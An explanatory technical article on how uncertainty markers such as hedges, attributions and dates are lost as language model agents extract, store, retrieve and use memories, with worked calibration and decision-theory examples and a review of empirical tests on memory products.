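# How uncertainty passes through the memory of language model agents

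## Where uncertainty enters an agent's memory

A language model agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and lets it work through many steps, calling tools such as search engines, calendars and databases. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next and works only from the text in its current input, which has a maximum size called the context window. Developers therefore attach a memory store, a database or file where the agent records information and looks it up later. Some of that information is well supported and some is a guess, and an agent that loses track of which is which will eventually act on a guess as if it were well supported.

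Suppose that on 12 May a developer, chatting with such an agent about release dates, writes, "someone said the test server probably moves on 1 June." "Probably" is a hedge, wording that marks a claim as less than certain, and "someone said" makes the claim hearsay from an unnamed person. In extraction, a model turns the message into an entry, and it may write simply "The test server moves on 1 June". Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, observed this kind of change in two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. In consolidation, a model merges and shortens entries, and it may combine the rumour with a confirmed note about the build server into one line on "the June server moves". During storage, an entry that kept "probably" stays the same even if the operations team postpones the move, so the word describes how uncertain the date was on 12 May, not how uncertain it is now. In retrieval,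 the search may return the entry but miss the later message that corrected it. In use, the reader model (the model that receives the entry and acts on it) may respond to "probably" by asking somebody, or may ignore it and book a deployment for 2 June.

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, distinguish propagation from estimation, calibration and communication. Estimation produces a signal of uncertainty, calibration adjusts its size to match actual outcomes, and communication makes it understandable to a person. Propagation concerns what happens to the signal when it crosses a boundary and its scope, form, consumer or role in a decision changes. The developer's "probably" can change in all four ways. It may come to cover two servers instead of one, become a number or disappear, reach a model instead of a colleague, and end up determining a deployment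 after starting as a passing remark. Losses tend to be permanent, and Xia and colleagues point out that later human oversight cannot restore a signal that disappeared at an interface between software components. *LProp* (2026), a paper on carrying uncertainty between an agent's steps, describes how the agent then treats a tentative judgment as a reliable premise in later steps.

### Documents by others, notes by the agent

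Agents read from two kinds of collection. The older kind is the document collection used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) traces RAG to 2020 work by Lewis and colleagues, who joined a text generator to a document retriever. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. Indexing software cuts documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The retriever converts each question in the same way and fetches the chunks with the nearest vectors. The system adds those chunks to the model's input, and the model generates an answer. An error at any step feeds into the next, and Ni and colleagues note that the combined error can be hard to trace to its source.

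Agent memory uses much of this machinery. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) describes RAG as read-only retrieval from a static corpus, and agent memory as a persistent store that the system keeps updating. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) adds that RAG mostly retrieves documents written by people, such as web pages, whereas memory-augmented systems index the agent's own past conversations and records of its work. These distinctions are not strict. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) classifies several designs that index an agent's past inputs as "RAG agents", and RAG can also draw on a document collection that changes daily, such as a company wiki.

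For uncertainty, who wrote a text matters more than how the agent stores and retrieves it. Whoever wrote the operations team's migration plan did not share the agent's misunderstandings, so if the plan also gives 1 June, that counts as evidence. An entry that the agent itself wrote on 12 May adds nothing to what the agent had heard that day. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can store a guess without recording its low confidence, then later retrieve the guess as a fact. Agent memory has this problem in addition to the usual problems of retrieval. Document collections can also lack information about sources. *Position* (Pink, Wu and colleagues, 2025) observes that simple RAG systems encode chunks of text without much detail about where the text came from.

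Research so far has focused mostly on retrieval. Lin and colleagues classified 120 papers and found more on retrieval than on any other stage. They found few methods designed specifically for memory, such as rules for when to write an entry and how far to trust what the agent wrote itself. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works on agents with lasting state and similarly found more work on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or repairing it.

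### The agent loop

Du writes the life of an agent with memory as two equations, which the agent runs through once per step *t*:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, xₜ is the input at this step, such as a user's message or a tool's output. Mₜ is the whole memory store, R is the reading operation, which selects the part of the store relevant to the input, and gₜ is the agent's current goals. The policy π, in practice a language model with its instructions, takes the input, the retrieved memory and the goals, and produces the action aₜ. In the second equation, U writes to the store and manages it. It takes the old memory, the input, the action, the environment's response oₜ and any reward-like signal rₜ, and returns the new memory Mₜ₊₁. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) divides the same work into writing,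 management and retrieval; U covers the first two and R the third. The model's weights do not change. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) stresses that memory affects behaviour only through what the agent retrieves.

Du notes that the equations depend on each other, since the agent's actions determine what it writes and its earlier entries shape its later actions. In the test server example, the input on 12 May is the developer's message, and U writes an entry. On 28 May the input is a request to plan next week's tests, R returns the entry, and π schedules the tests around a move on 1 June. U then records the plan. The store now holds two entries that mention 1 June. An agent searching it on 30 May could easily mistake them for two independent pieces of evidence, although the second is based on the first, and the first on a rumour.

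Du gives Mₜ the same role as the belief state in a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that cannot fully observe the world. The belief state summarises the agent's history. A classical solver updates it by Bayes' rule, so it is a probability distribution and carries uncertainty by construction. A language model agent updates its memory by writing and filing text, which can express uncertainty, but nothing in U guarantees that it will.

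### Four kinds of store

A verbatim log keeps each message unchanged, usually with a vector for search. The developer's sentence survives word for word, including "someone said", and a store of this kind did keep the tentative phrasing when Kwon ran it alongside the two products. But the log also keeps every later remark on the subject, and the model that reads it has to reconcile them. Papers disagree about whether a log is harder to search. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) reports that extracted facts, which combine several turns of dialogue, match queries more precisely. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026), an analysis of a verbatim-first system called MemPalace, argues that verbatim text matches better because users tend to repeat their own words, and a model's paraphrase makes the entry less similar to them. Both may well be right, since a log should do better when the question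 echoes one old message, and extracted facts when the answer is scattered over several.

An extracted-fact store holds short standalone statements, such as "Test server move: 1 June", that a model has written from the conversation. They are compact and easy to read, but the model has to choose them before anyone knows what later questions will need. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) notes that any mistake or invention made during extraction stays in the store and harms later work. If the developer also discards the original dialogue, the lost detail can't be recovered, as *Rethinking How to Remember* points out. Keeping the source's words beside the fact limits this damage. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) gives a small example using the instruction "use type hints everywhere". A summariser kept the preference for type hints but dropped "everywhere", while an entry with a field for the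 quoted words preserved the whole instruction. This is an easy case, a single fact stated once and clearly, but "probably" is just as short and easy to drop, and it determines what the agent should do.

A running summary is a block of text that a model periodically rewrites so that a growing history still fits in the context window. It needs no database, and anyone can read it. Its characteristic fault is what Du calls summarisation drift, in which each rewrite discards details that came up rarely. In his example, an agent handles 50 interactions a day, and after a week the 350 turns have been compressed at least three times. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive the first compression but be gone by the third. The figures are hypothetical, but Du says the pattern matches problems reported in deployed assistants. If someone makes a remark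 only once, any hedge in it is at risk of being discarded in the same way.

A temporal graph stores things as nodes and the relations between them as links, with times attached. The test server would be a node, and a link would connect it to the move, with 1 June as the date of the move and 12 May as the date of the report. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* groups knowledge graphs with event timelines as structures that an agent builds after taking in its material and then consults to answer questions. Structured stores support queries that similarity search handles badly, such as finding every failure of one service in the last seven days, but Du notes that somebody must design the schema in advance. The graph can record doubt about the move if the schema gives links fields for a source and a probability, but "probably" is lost if a link holds only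 a subject, a relation and a date.

Production systems mostly combine these forms. MemGPT, one of Du's examples, keeps a working text in the context window, and a searchable database of past messages and a vector-indexed archive outside it. The same remark can therefore be stored in several versions, and how doubtful the move looks to the reader model depends on which version the search returns.

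### Five doubts about one date

By the time the agent acts, it can have the date of the move wrong for any of five reasons:

- the source was wrong;
- the extraction was unfaithful to the source;
- the claim was true once and no longer holds;
- the search returned the wrong entry, or missed the right one;
- the reader model reasoned badly from a sound entry.

Doubt about the source exists before the memory system acts. Lin and colleagues start from the standard division between aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise or ambiguity in the matter itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. If the operations team has fixed the date and the colleague was repeating gossip, the doubt is epistemic and one message to the team can resolve it. If the date depends on a delivery that may not arrive, asking will not settle it yet. In either case, memory can only record who made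 the claim and how firmly.

Anyone who still has the original message can compare it with the memory entry to see how accurate the extraction was. It is harder to tell whether the claim still holds, because an outdated entry looks the same as it did when the agent wrote it. Kwon built sessions in which a user called Alice was described early on as an administrator, but her true clearance was later lower. Mem0 and LangMem both updated the entry when the correction came up in the same session. When the correction happened outside anything the agent saw, both kept the old claim as an unqualified statement, with nothing to mark its age.

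Retrieval can fail even when the store is perfect. In Du's example, an agent is asked "Why did that crash?" The useful record is a crash log from two sessions ago, but the stored sentence most similar to the question may be a different one. Ni and colleagues describe work by Fang and colleagues in which passages on the right topic that lacked the answer, or contained a wrong one, misled models more than unrelated passages did. An entry about the *staging* server moving on 1 July would be one such misleading passage. Even with the right entry in its input, a model can reach the wrong conclusion. Lin and colleagues cite findings that accuracy drops when the supporting passage is in the middle of a long input, and that the order of conflicting documents can change the answer.

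The five kinds of uncertainty are kept separate because they call for different responses. An agent that doubts the source should ask the operations team, and one that doubts the extraction should reread the original message. If the memory may be out of date, the agent should check the date again. If it doubts the search, it should try another query, and if it doubts its reasoning, it should recheck the inference. It cannot work out which of these to do from a single overall score of 0.6. Lin and colleagues raise this objection to methods that compress different kinds of uncertainty into one number. Separate estimates can still be combined into an overall probability, but the calculation must account for how the doubts depend on one another.

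### Confidence and calibration

A system's confidence in a claim is the probability it assigns to the claim being true. The model's output may include it ("about 70% sure"), or developers may infer it from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words or from how often repeated attempts agree. Developers must compare those attempts by meaning, since "1 June" and "the first of June" are the same answer.

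Confidence is calibrated when it matches frequency. Of all the claims that a system holds at 70%, about 70% should turn out true. In symbols, with *c* for the confidence and Y equal to 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the system uses. Take five invented entries from an agent's memory:

| Entry | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
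| The build server has 64 GB of memory | 0.9 | true (1) | 0.01 |
| The staging password expires in May | 0.9 | false (0) | 0.81 |
| The licence renewal is due in July | 0.7 | true (1) | 0.09 |
| Priya owns the release checklist | 0.7 | true (1) | 0.09 |
| Friday's demo is off | 0.3 | false (0) | 0.09 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Here the squared errors add up to 1.09, and dividing by five gives 0.218. Most of the total comes from one confident mistake, the password. The score is strictly proper, which means a system minimises its expected score only by reporting the probability it actually holds.

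Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. With bins of width 0.2, one of the two claims at 0.9 is true, so the gap is 0.4; both claims at 0.7 are true, so the gap is 0.3; and the one claim at 0.3 is false, so the gap is also 0.3. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.34. With only two bins, split at 0.5, the four upper claims have an average confidence of 0.8 and three of them are true, so the gap is 0.05 and the ECE falls to 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10. It falls because overconfidence at 0.9 and underconfidence at 0.7 largely cancel in the wider bin. Using only five predictions exaggerates the effect, but Lin and colleagues report that the choice of bins can also change which of two methods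 ranks higher on real data.

A well-calibrated system can still be uninformative. Three of the five entries are true, so a system that gave every one of them 0.6 would have an ECE of zero but could not tell the password from the build server. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.218 of the agent in the table. A standard decomposition, which Lin and colleagues attribute to Murphy, explains the difference. The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating likely claims from unlikely ones, plus a term that depends only on how many claims are true. This gives 0.118 − 0.140 + 0.240 for the agent in the table and 0 − 0 + 0.240 for the constant system. The agent is badly calibrated but more informative, and its credit for separating claims outweighs its penalty for miscalibration.

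Both measures require knowing whether each claim was true. A question-answering test has an answer key for this. For an entry in an agent's memory, the correct answer may not be known until weeks later, as will happen with the test server, or may never be known. Lin and colleagues list missing labels in the middle of a task as a limitation of both measures for agents.

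## Calculating how far a remembered claim can be trusted

An ideal memory would return each statement with the probability that it is true when read. No real agent has all the numbers needed to calculate this probability, but the calculation is short and gives a standard for judging the confidence of real systems.

In a version of the test server example with a longer gap between writing and retrieval, the developer writes on 29 March that the server will probably move on 1 June. The agent retrieves the entry 60 days later, on 28 May, while planning the next week's tests. The claim is true on a given day only if the operations team's plan on that day has 1 June as the date of the move.

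### From five doubts to one probability

Four of the five doubts concern the retrieved statement itself. The probabilities in the table are invented, though not absurd.

| Event | What has to go right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| S | The claim was true when the developer made it | 0.70 |
| F | The entry gives the server and date that the developer gave | 0.95 |
| C | A claim that was true then is still true | 0.79 |
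| T | The entry concerns the server that the agent is asking about | 0.97 |

By the chain rule of probability, the chance that all four hold is

Pr(S, F, C, T) = Pr(S) × Pr(F | S) × Pr(C | S, F) × Pr(T | S, F, C)

where the bar means "given that". With the numbers in the table this comes to 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.79 × 0.97 ≈ 0.51. The fifth doubt, bad reasoning by the reader model, affects what the agent concludes from the statement. If the model draws the right conclusion from a true statement 90% of the time, the conclusion has a probability of about 0.46, and a plan with many such steps needs a confidence of its own.

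The word "probably" affects only the first row. If an entry drops it, the reader no longer has any reason to use 0.70 instead of something higher. The omission does not lower the 0.95, because the entry can still give the right server and date.

The 0.79 comes from a half-life, the time after which half of the claims that were once true have stopped being true. If every surviving claim has the same small chance of lapsing each day, the share still true after *t* days is

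c(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the half-life. A half-life of 180 days corresponds to a chance of about 0.4% a day, and after 60 days the share is 2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.79. If the developer had written on 12 May, as in the original example, only 16 days would have passed, the share would be 0.94 and the product 0.61. The model is crude for scheduled events. A team may well postpone a move in the last week, when it discovers that it isn't ready, so the daily chance is not constant. Claims also differ in kind, and somebody's place of birth doesn't lapse at all. Developers can give each kind of claim its own half-life, but that does not help with the last-minute postponement.

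*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses age to lower an entry's relevance score, but not the probability stored with it. The system multiplies the score by a decay factor for every time step since the entry's last update. A search is therefore less likely to return an old entry, but if it does, the entry still has the probability it had at its last update.

Now suppose that the entry reads "The test server moves on 1 June", and that the reader model assigns a 95% probability to any unhedged sentence in its memory. At that probability, 95 out of a hundred such entries should be true, but only about 51 would be. The model's expected Brier score would be 0.44, compared with 0.25 for a reader that reported 0.51. A later note that the agent copied from this entry should not raise the 0.51 probability.

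### What the multiplication assumes

The chain rule holds for any four events, but using general success rates in place of its conditional probabilities assumes that the errors are independent. For example, extraction must be as reliable for rumours as for other claims. Treating the product as the probability that the retrieved statement is true also assumes that every error makes the statement false.

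Independence matters little in this example. The 0.79 already applies only to claims that were true when made, so multiplying 0.70 by 0.79 to get about 0.55 does not require independence. Extraction fails for 5% of entries and matching for 3%. The result falls to 0.47 if each of these failures hits a different entry that would otherwise have been true, and stays at 0.55 if they hit only entries that were already false.

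The other assumption can matter more, since a statement can be true by luck. The developer's colleague may have guessed 1 June in March, and the team may then have settled on that date in April. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a real software project in which a model rewrote a memory without new evidence and added that an earlier revision was complete. Nothing in the model's input supported this addition, but it matched the historical record and so raised the measured accuracy. If one failure in ten leaves the server statement true, the probability that it is true becomes 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.49 ≈ 0.56. The share of failures that leave a claim true could be much larger for a yes-or-no claim such as "the server has moved", because a false yes-or-no claim becomes true as soon as the situation changes, while a date can be wrong in many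 ways.

### Why rereading the entry does not bring the hedge back

Even a stronger model cannot work out that the flat sentence deserves only 0.51 if it has nothing but the entry to go on. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. The mutual information of X and Y, written I(Y; X), is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y, in bits, from learning X. If a process produces Z from X alone, then I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X), which means that the process can lose information about Y but cannot add any.

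Wang (2026), in *Mnemon*, applies the inequality to extraction. Let H be the history of conversations, D the recent dialogue, Y what the agent's reply should convey, and φ an extraction method that the developer fixed before anyone asked a question. Then

I(Y; D, φ(H)) ≤ I(Y; D, H)

and the two sides are equal only if the extracted entries keep everything the history reveals about the answer to every question that might come up.

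For example, one developer writes that the test server "probably moves on 1 June", and another writes that it "moves on 1 June, operations confirmed it". Extraction turns both messages into "The test server moves on 1 June", so any later summary, rating or check that uses only this sentence treats the two cases alike. Lin, Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for decisions. If two equally likely histories leave the same entry but require opposite answers, every reader that has only the entry is wrong half the time, however much it computes. Liao and colleagues make the same point about systems that save only the most likely conclusion. The agent has to gather new evidence before it can again support the alternatives it discarded.

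A model can still add "probably" back to the sentence because it knows that server moves often slip. But it would do this for the confirmed date as well as for the rumour, because this kind of general knowledge lowers its confidence in all the entries without identifying the doubtful ones.

The remedy is to keep the raw records. Wang points out that an index stored beside them loses no information, because they can still be read. In the example with two histories, Lin, Zhu and colleagues show that access to an archive that fails with probability *q* reduces the error from 1/2 to *q*/2, so an archive that fails one time in ten leaves an error of 5%. Raw records are not sufficient, however, because the context window is limited and somebody or something must still pick out the right ones. The inequality limits what a perfect reader could do, but real readers can do worse when given more text.

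### What a lost hedge costs

Suppose the agent can either book the deployment at once or ask the operations team first. Asking causes 1 unit of delay, and booking on a wrong date causes 5. If the date is right with probability *p*, booking causes an average delay of 5(1 − *p*), so it is better only when *p* is above 0.8. At 0.51, the average delay from booking is 2.45 units, so the agent should ask. A reader that treats the unhedged sentence as 95% certain calculates an average delay of 0.25 units and books. Losing the hedge changes the action and adds 1.45 units of delay on average.

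A careful reader that knows its memory drops hedges can avoid the worst of this, but it still does worse than it would if the hedges were kept. Suppose half of the dates it retrieves were recently confirmed and are true with probability 0.95, while the other half are old rumours with probability 0.51, marked only by the word "probably". If the memory keeps the hedges, the reader books on the confirmed dates and asks about the rumours. If the memory drops them all, every date has a probability of 0.73, and the reader does best by always asking. The table also includes a memory that drops half of the hedges at random. Its last column is for a reader that treats every entry without a hedge as 95% certain.

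| Hedges kept | Information about truth, in bits | Cost per decision, best reader | Cost per decision, trusting reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Half | 0.06 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| None | 0 | 1.000 | 1.350 |

Losing half of the hedges does almost as much damage as losing all of them for the best reader, and half as much for the trusting reader. When hedges go missing at random, the absence of a hedge is no longer good evidence that an entry is true. Entries without one are now true 80% of the time instead of 95%, so booking on them brings little benefit. These figures depend on the costs assumed, but keeping most hedges may not preserve most of their value. In the middle row, more than a quarter of the information survives but only about 3% of the best reader's saving, so the loss measured in bits understates the damage to that reader.

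*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) shows when one source of information is better than another for every decision. An "experiment" is any observation whose probabilities depend on the state of the world, so reading a memory entry is an experiment on whether its claim is true. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, for every set of actions and losses, a decision-maker with A can achieve any expected losses achievable with B. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone could imitate B by randomly altering A's results, without looking at the world again.

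Such an alteration is called a garbling. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* represents it as a table of probabilities. For the memory that drops half of the hedges, an entry without a hedge stays as it is, and a hedged entry loses its hedge with probability 0.5. A reader who has all the hedges could reproduce this memory by tossing a coin to decide which to discard, so having them all is never a disadvantage if the reader uses them properly. A reader of the garbled memory cannot reproduce the original in the same way because, as QuantEcon explains, garbling only pulls beliefs towards the prior, the belief held before looking. In the example, 0.95 falls to 0.80 and then to 0.73.

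Conversely, if A is at least as good as B for every decision, then B is a garbling of A. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for two possible states, which covers any claim that is either true or false. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes and extends the result to experiments with infinitely many.

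The theorem leaves many pairs of memories unranked. If one memory keeps the source of each claim but not its date, and another does the reverse, neither is a garbling of the other, and which is better depends on the decisions ahead. Lin, Zhu and colleagues give a small numerical case with two independent coin flips. One memory stores the first flip and the other stores the second. A later question is about the first flip with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise about the second. Depending on that probability, either memory can have the lower error rate, by up to 0.3.

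### Original, retained and realised value

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* builds on Blackwell, and its main addition is a way to track value along the whole path from history to action. Lin, Zhu and colleagues measure value as the reduction in expected loss relative to an empty memory. The original value of a history is the reduction that the best permitted reader could get from it. The retained value is the reduction that the best reader could get from the stored entries, and the realised value is the reduction that the agent's actual reader gets from them.

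In the deployment example, an agent with an empty memory would always ask, for a loss of 1. The messages with their hedges have an original value of 0.375. After extraction drops every hedge, the retained value is zero. The trusting reader's realised value is −0.35, so it would do better with no memory. A single accuracy score for the system would not show that extraction lost 0.375 and the reader another 0.35.

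The paper's example involves three software projects. Verbena can make a release only if Quince has finished its implementation and Rue has a valid audit receipt. Each of these two conditions has an even chance of holding. An error about Quince or Rue adds 1/4 to the loss, and an error about the release adds 1/2. The lowest expected loss is 3/8 without memory and zero with the full history. A memory that keeps only Quince's status lowers the expected loss to 1/4, a reduction of 1/8 out of a possible 3/8. A reader that falls back on a default plan whenever either fact is missing still has an expected loss of 3/8, so it gains nothing from the useful information in that memory.

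They also show that an entry can be valuable without containing any information about the answer. Four archive slots each hold a random bit, and the answer is the bit in one particular slot. An entry that identifies the slot has zero mutual information with the answer, but if the agent can look up only one slot, the entry reduces the agent's error from 3/8 to zero. A link from the server entry to the developer's message works the same way. It lets the agent recover "probably" in one step, although it does not make 1 June any more or less likely. Developers who judge provenance by how much it reveals about the answer will therefore undervalue it.

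The paper also accounts for the loss added by keeping and using such a route back to the source. Let *G* be the reduction in loss from reading the source in a given situation, *c* the loss added by the reading itself, and *c₀* the loss added by keeping the route available. The route's net value is the average of max(G − c, 0), minus *c₀*. In the three-project example, reading Rue's receipt reduces loss by 3/8 if Quince has finished and by 1/8 if not. If *c* is 1/4 and *c₀* is 1/32, an agent that reads only when Quince has finished has a total loss of 7/32, compared with 8/32 for an agent without the route and 9/32 for one that reads every time. For the deployments, a link to the original message is worth having if reading and upkeep together add less than 0.375 to the loss per decision.

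The experiments cover 3,075 questions from three public benchmarks, with DeepSeek Flash and GPT-4.1-mini as readers. Before seeing any question, a model condensed each history into a ledger of at most 4,096 bytes. A keyword search could also fetch up to 4,096 bytes of the original text. On LongMemEval-S, a benchmark with 38 to 62 sessions per history, DeepSeek scored 0.39 with the ledger, 0.41 with the fetched text, 0.60 with both and 0.67 with the complete history. GPT-4.1-mini gained similarly from having both. On PersonaMem, which tests knowledge of a user's changing preferences, adding the fetched text to the ledger raised DeepSeek's score by only 0.015, which could not be distinguished from zero, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.039.

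On LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations, both readers scored higher with the ledger and fetched text than with the complete history: 0.55 against 0.54 for DeepSeek, and 0.59 against 0.54 for GPT-4.1-mini. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which concerns the best possible reader. The reversal came from questions whose answers were not in the conversation. On answerable questions, the complete history scored higher by a little under 0.02.

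These results are decent evidence for keeping the original text available alongside a short memory. They do not measure the harm from losing a hedge, because the benchmarks score answers but not confidence in them. A single model wrote all the ledgers, and most of the authors work at MemTensor, which develops memory systems for agents.

### Which numbers a system can estimate

Extraction is the easiest step to measure if the developer has kept the original messages. The developer can then sample entries and compare each one with its source. If 10 out of 200 give the wrong server or date, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. Hedged claims need a separate sample, because an average over all entries can hide a high error rate among the few that matter most. Checking whether retrieved entries concern the right server takes similar work. Finding relevant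 entries that the search missed is harder, because it means going through the rest of the store.

Logs can also provide a half-life. Under the constant-chance model, the estimate is ln 2 (about 0.693) times the days the system has tracked each entry, summed over all entries, divided by the number of changes recorded. Fifty changes in 13,000 entry-days give a half-life of 180 days. But a log records only the changes that reached the agent, and a correction can happen elsewhere, as in Kwon's tests. If 75 changes actually occurred, the half-life is 120 days, the share of entries still true after 60 days is 0.71, and the figure for the server claim falls from 0.51 to 0.46.

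The 0.70 is the hardest of the four numbers to support. A developer can look up how often this colleague's "probably" turned out right, but only for claims with a known outcome. Lin, Zhu and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some outcomes are unknown. With *n* claims, *w* known errors and *u* unresolved, the error rate in the sample lies between w/n and (w + u)/n. If 10 of 40 hedged claims proved false and 8 were never settled, between 25% and 45% were false, and the server claim has a probability between 0.40 and 0.55. For a speaker with no record, the number is a guess. The developer also has to guess what share of errors leave a claim true by luck, and assume that this rumour resembles the earlier ones. The agent may not need to resolve these uncertainties before it acts, because even 0.55 is far below the 0.8 at which booking becomes worthwhile.

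## Writing a memory without making it more certain than its source

Extraction prompts commonly ask for entries that make sense on their own. The prompt in *DimMem* (2026), a design for structured agent memory, requires each memory to be "one complete, self-contained, retrievable sentence". This helps with search, since "she said it might be then" is useless a month later. But a model can shorten "Someone said the test server probably moves on 1 June" to "The test server moves on 1 June" and still meet the requirement, because "someone said" and "probably" don't help identify the server or the date.

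### Flat facts from casual remarks

In *Manufactured Confidence* (June 2026), Kwon gave three memory stores the same false remark, that Alice had become an administrator the week before. Her true clearance was viewer, a lower level. Two of the stores, mem0 and LangMem, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract facts. In all ten trials, both stored the administrator clearance without mentioning that a user had reported it. The third store, a control, saved each message word for word with its speaker, so it kept the attribution every time.

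Kwon then tried five wordings, and both products turned every one into a bare fact. In one, "Alice made admin last Friday" came between a remark about a broken coffee machine and a goodbye. Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". The model had only converted "last Friday" into a date, but the date makes the entry look like a personnel record.

These tests show less about hedges than the paper's summary suggests. None of the five remarks contains a word like "probably" or "reportedly", and one even begins "Just confirming". The products removed the evidence that a user had mentioned the promotion in passing. The control store got a perfect score partly because it puts "user:" before each message, which the scoring program counts as an attribution.

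To find out whether the extraction model was responsible, Kwon ran mem0 with four different ones:

| Extraction model | Entries with no marker of uncertainty | Entries with no attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The middle column suggests that none of the four models reliably marked an unverified remark as unverified. Kwon takes it to mean that every model removes hedges, but the remarks had no hedge words to remove.

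A smaller test by Kwon did use hedge words. It gave claims about twelve people to Zep, a hosted memory service built on a temporal graph. "Probably an admin" produced no unqualified fact for any of them. When a promotion was introduced with "rumor has it", Zep stored it as an unqualified fact for 11 of the 12, and a claim attributed to somebody lost its attribution for all 12. Zep also keeps the original message, but a search may return the unqualified fact from the graph. Losing hearsay markers this way is bad because many reader models already treat "reportedly" much like a plain assertion.

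The hedge is lost when the model rewrites the message, not when the text is indexed for search. Kwon converted hedged and confident sentences into vectors with the same embedding model that mem0 used, and a simple linear classifier separated the two kinds perfectly, even for people absent from its training data. However, similarity search makes little use of this difference. The hedged sentences were about as close to "Alice's clearance is admin" as a confident paraphrase was.

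### How often entries lose their standing

In *FACTWASH*, a follow-up from August, Kwon (2026) uses "factwashing" to describe this failure, in which a rewrite keeps a claim but removes who said it, how sure they were or when it held. To see how common this is, Kwon had a model extract memories from business emails in the public Enron archive, then labelled 101 of the memories by hand without seeing an automatic check's verdicts. Of the 94 usable entries, 29 would have misled a later reader. Only 2 of those 29 had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on the claim. The other 27 were wrong, invented or inferred. One read "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", but the email had only asked the two of them whether logistics could build a report.

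Among 20 bad entries from conversations containing hearsay, 11 (55%) had lost their standing. The 55% and the earlier 7% are both shares of the bad entries, but Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, later misstates the 55% as a share of all entries from hearsay. The difference between the two figures is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.0005), but Kwon had constructed the conversations to contain hearsay and had labelled them by a different procedure. The comparison shows that the main error depends on the material. An agent that stores business email may first need protection against invented facts, while one that listens to office chat may first need protection against lost hedges.

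*FACTWASH* also includes a run of mem0 on ten remarks that did contain hedged hearsay, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the extraction model. Mem0 stored nothing for two of them, and the automatic check flagged five of the eight entries mem0 wrote. Mem0 turned "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" into a promotion "around late July or early August 2026". With so few entries, the 95% interval for the flag rate runs from 31% to 86%. The check also wrongly flagged one of five entries from confident, properly sourced statements.

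### Tests by other researchers

All of this evidence comes from one independent researcher, Kwon. Kwon invented the conversations, apart from the emails. Most tests had only a handful of items, and the models date from mid-2026 or earlier. Kwon also labelled the entries alone, and a second blind pass over 40 of them gave the same label for 28.

The closest independent test concerns verb tense and time expressions, and it includes newer models. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida", which suggests that the job may be temporary, and "I work at Corvida". DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.2 each wrote a memory from every statement. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works" and left the other statement unchanged. The reverse never happened. The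 same one-way change appeared in all 11 models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5.

Random rewording would have produced some changes in both directions. But people usually write notes in the simple present, and a model that copied this style would make the same changes, so the pattern does not show that models prefer certainty. The researchers say they measured the loss but did not establish its cause.

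They also ran three memory systems that have their own extraction steps, including Graphiti, the open-source graph engine behind Zep, and Letta, the successor to MemGPT.

| System | Extraction model | "Is working" became "works" |
|---|---|---|
| mem0 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49 of 128 |
| mem0 | Gemini 3 Flash | 15 of 128 |
| Graphiti | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 of 95 |
| Letta | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62 of 90 |

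With DeepSeek, mem0 also removed "for now" from 91 of 128 statements and "at the moment" from 104, usually leaving only a date. These phrases are explicit qualifiers, so removing them is the closest case here to removing "probably". In 40 of its 47 cases, Graphiti stored the same sentence that it wrote from "I work at Corvida" or its equivalent. The loss was less common in statements from real conversations and existing benchmarks, where the three main models changed 5 to 9 of about 28 such verbs.

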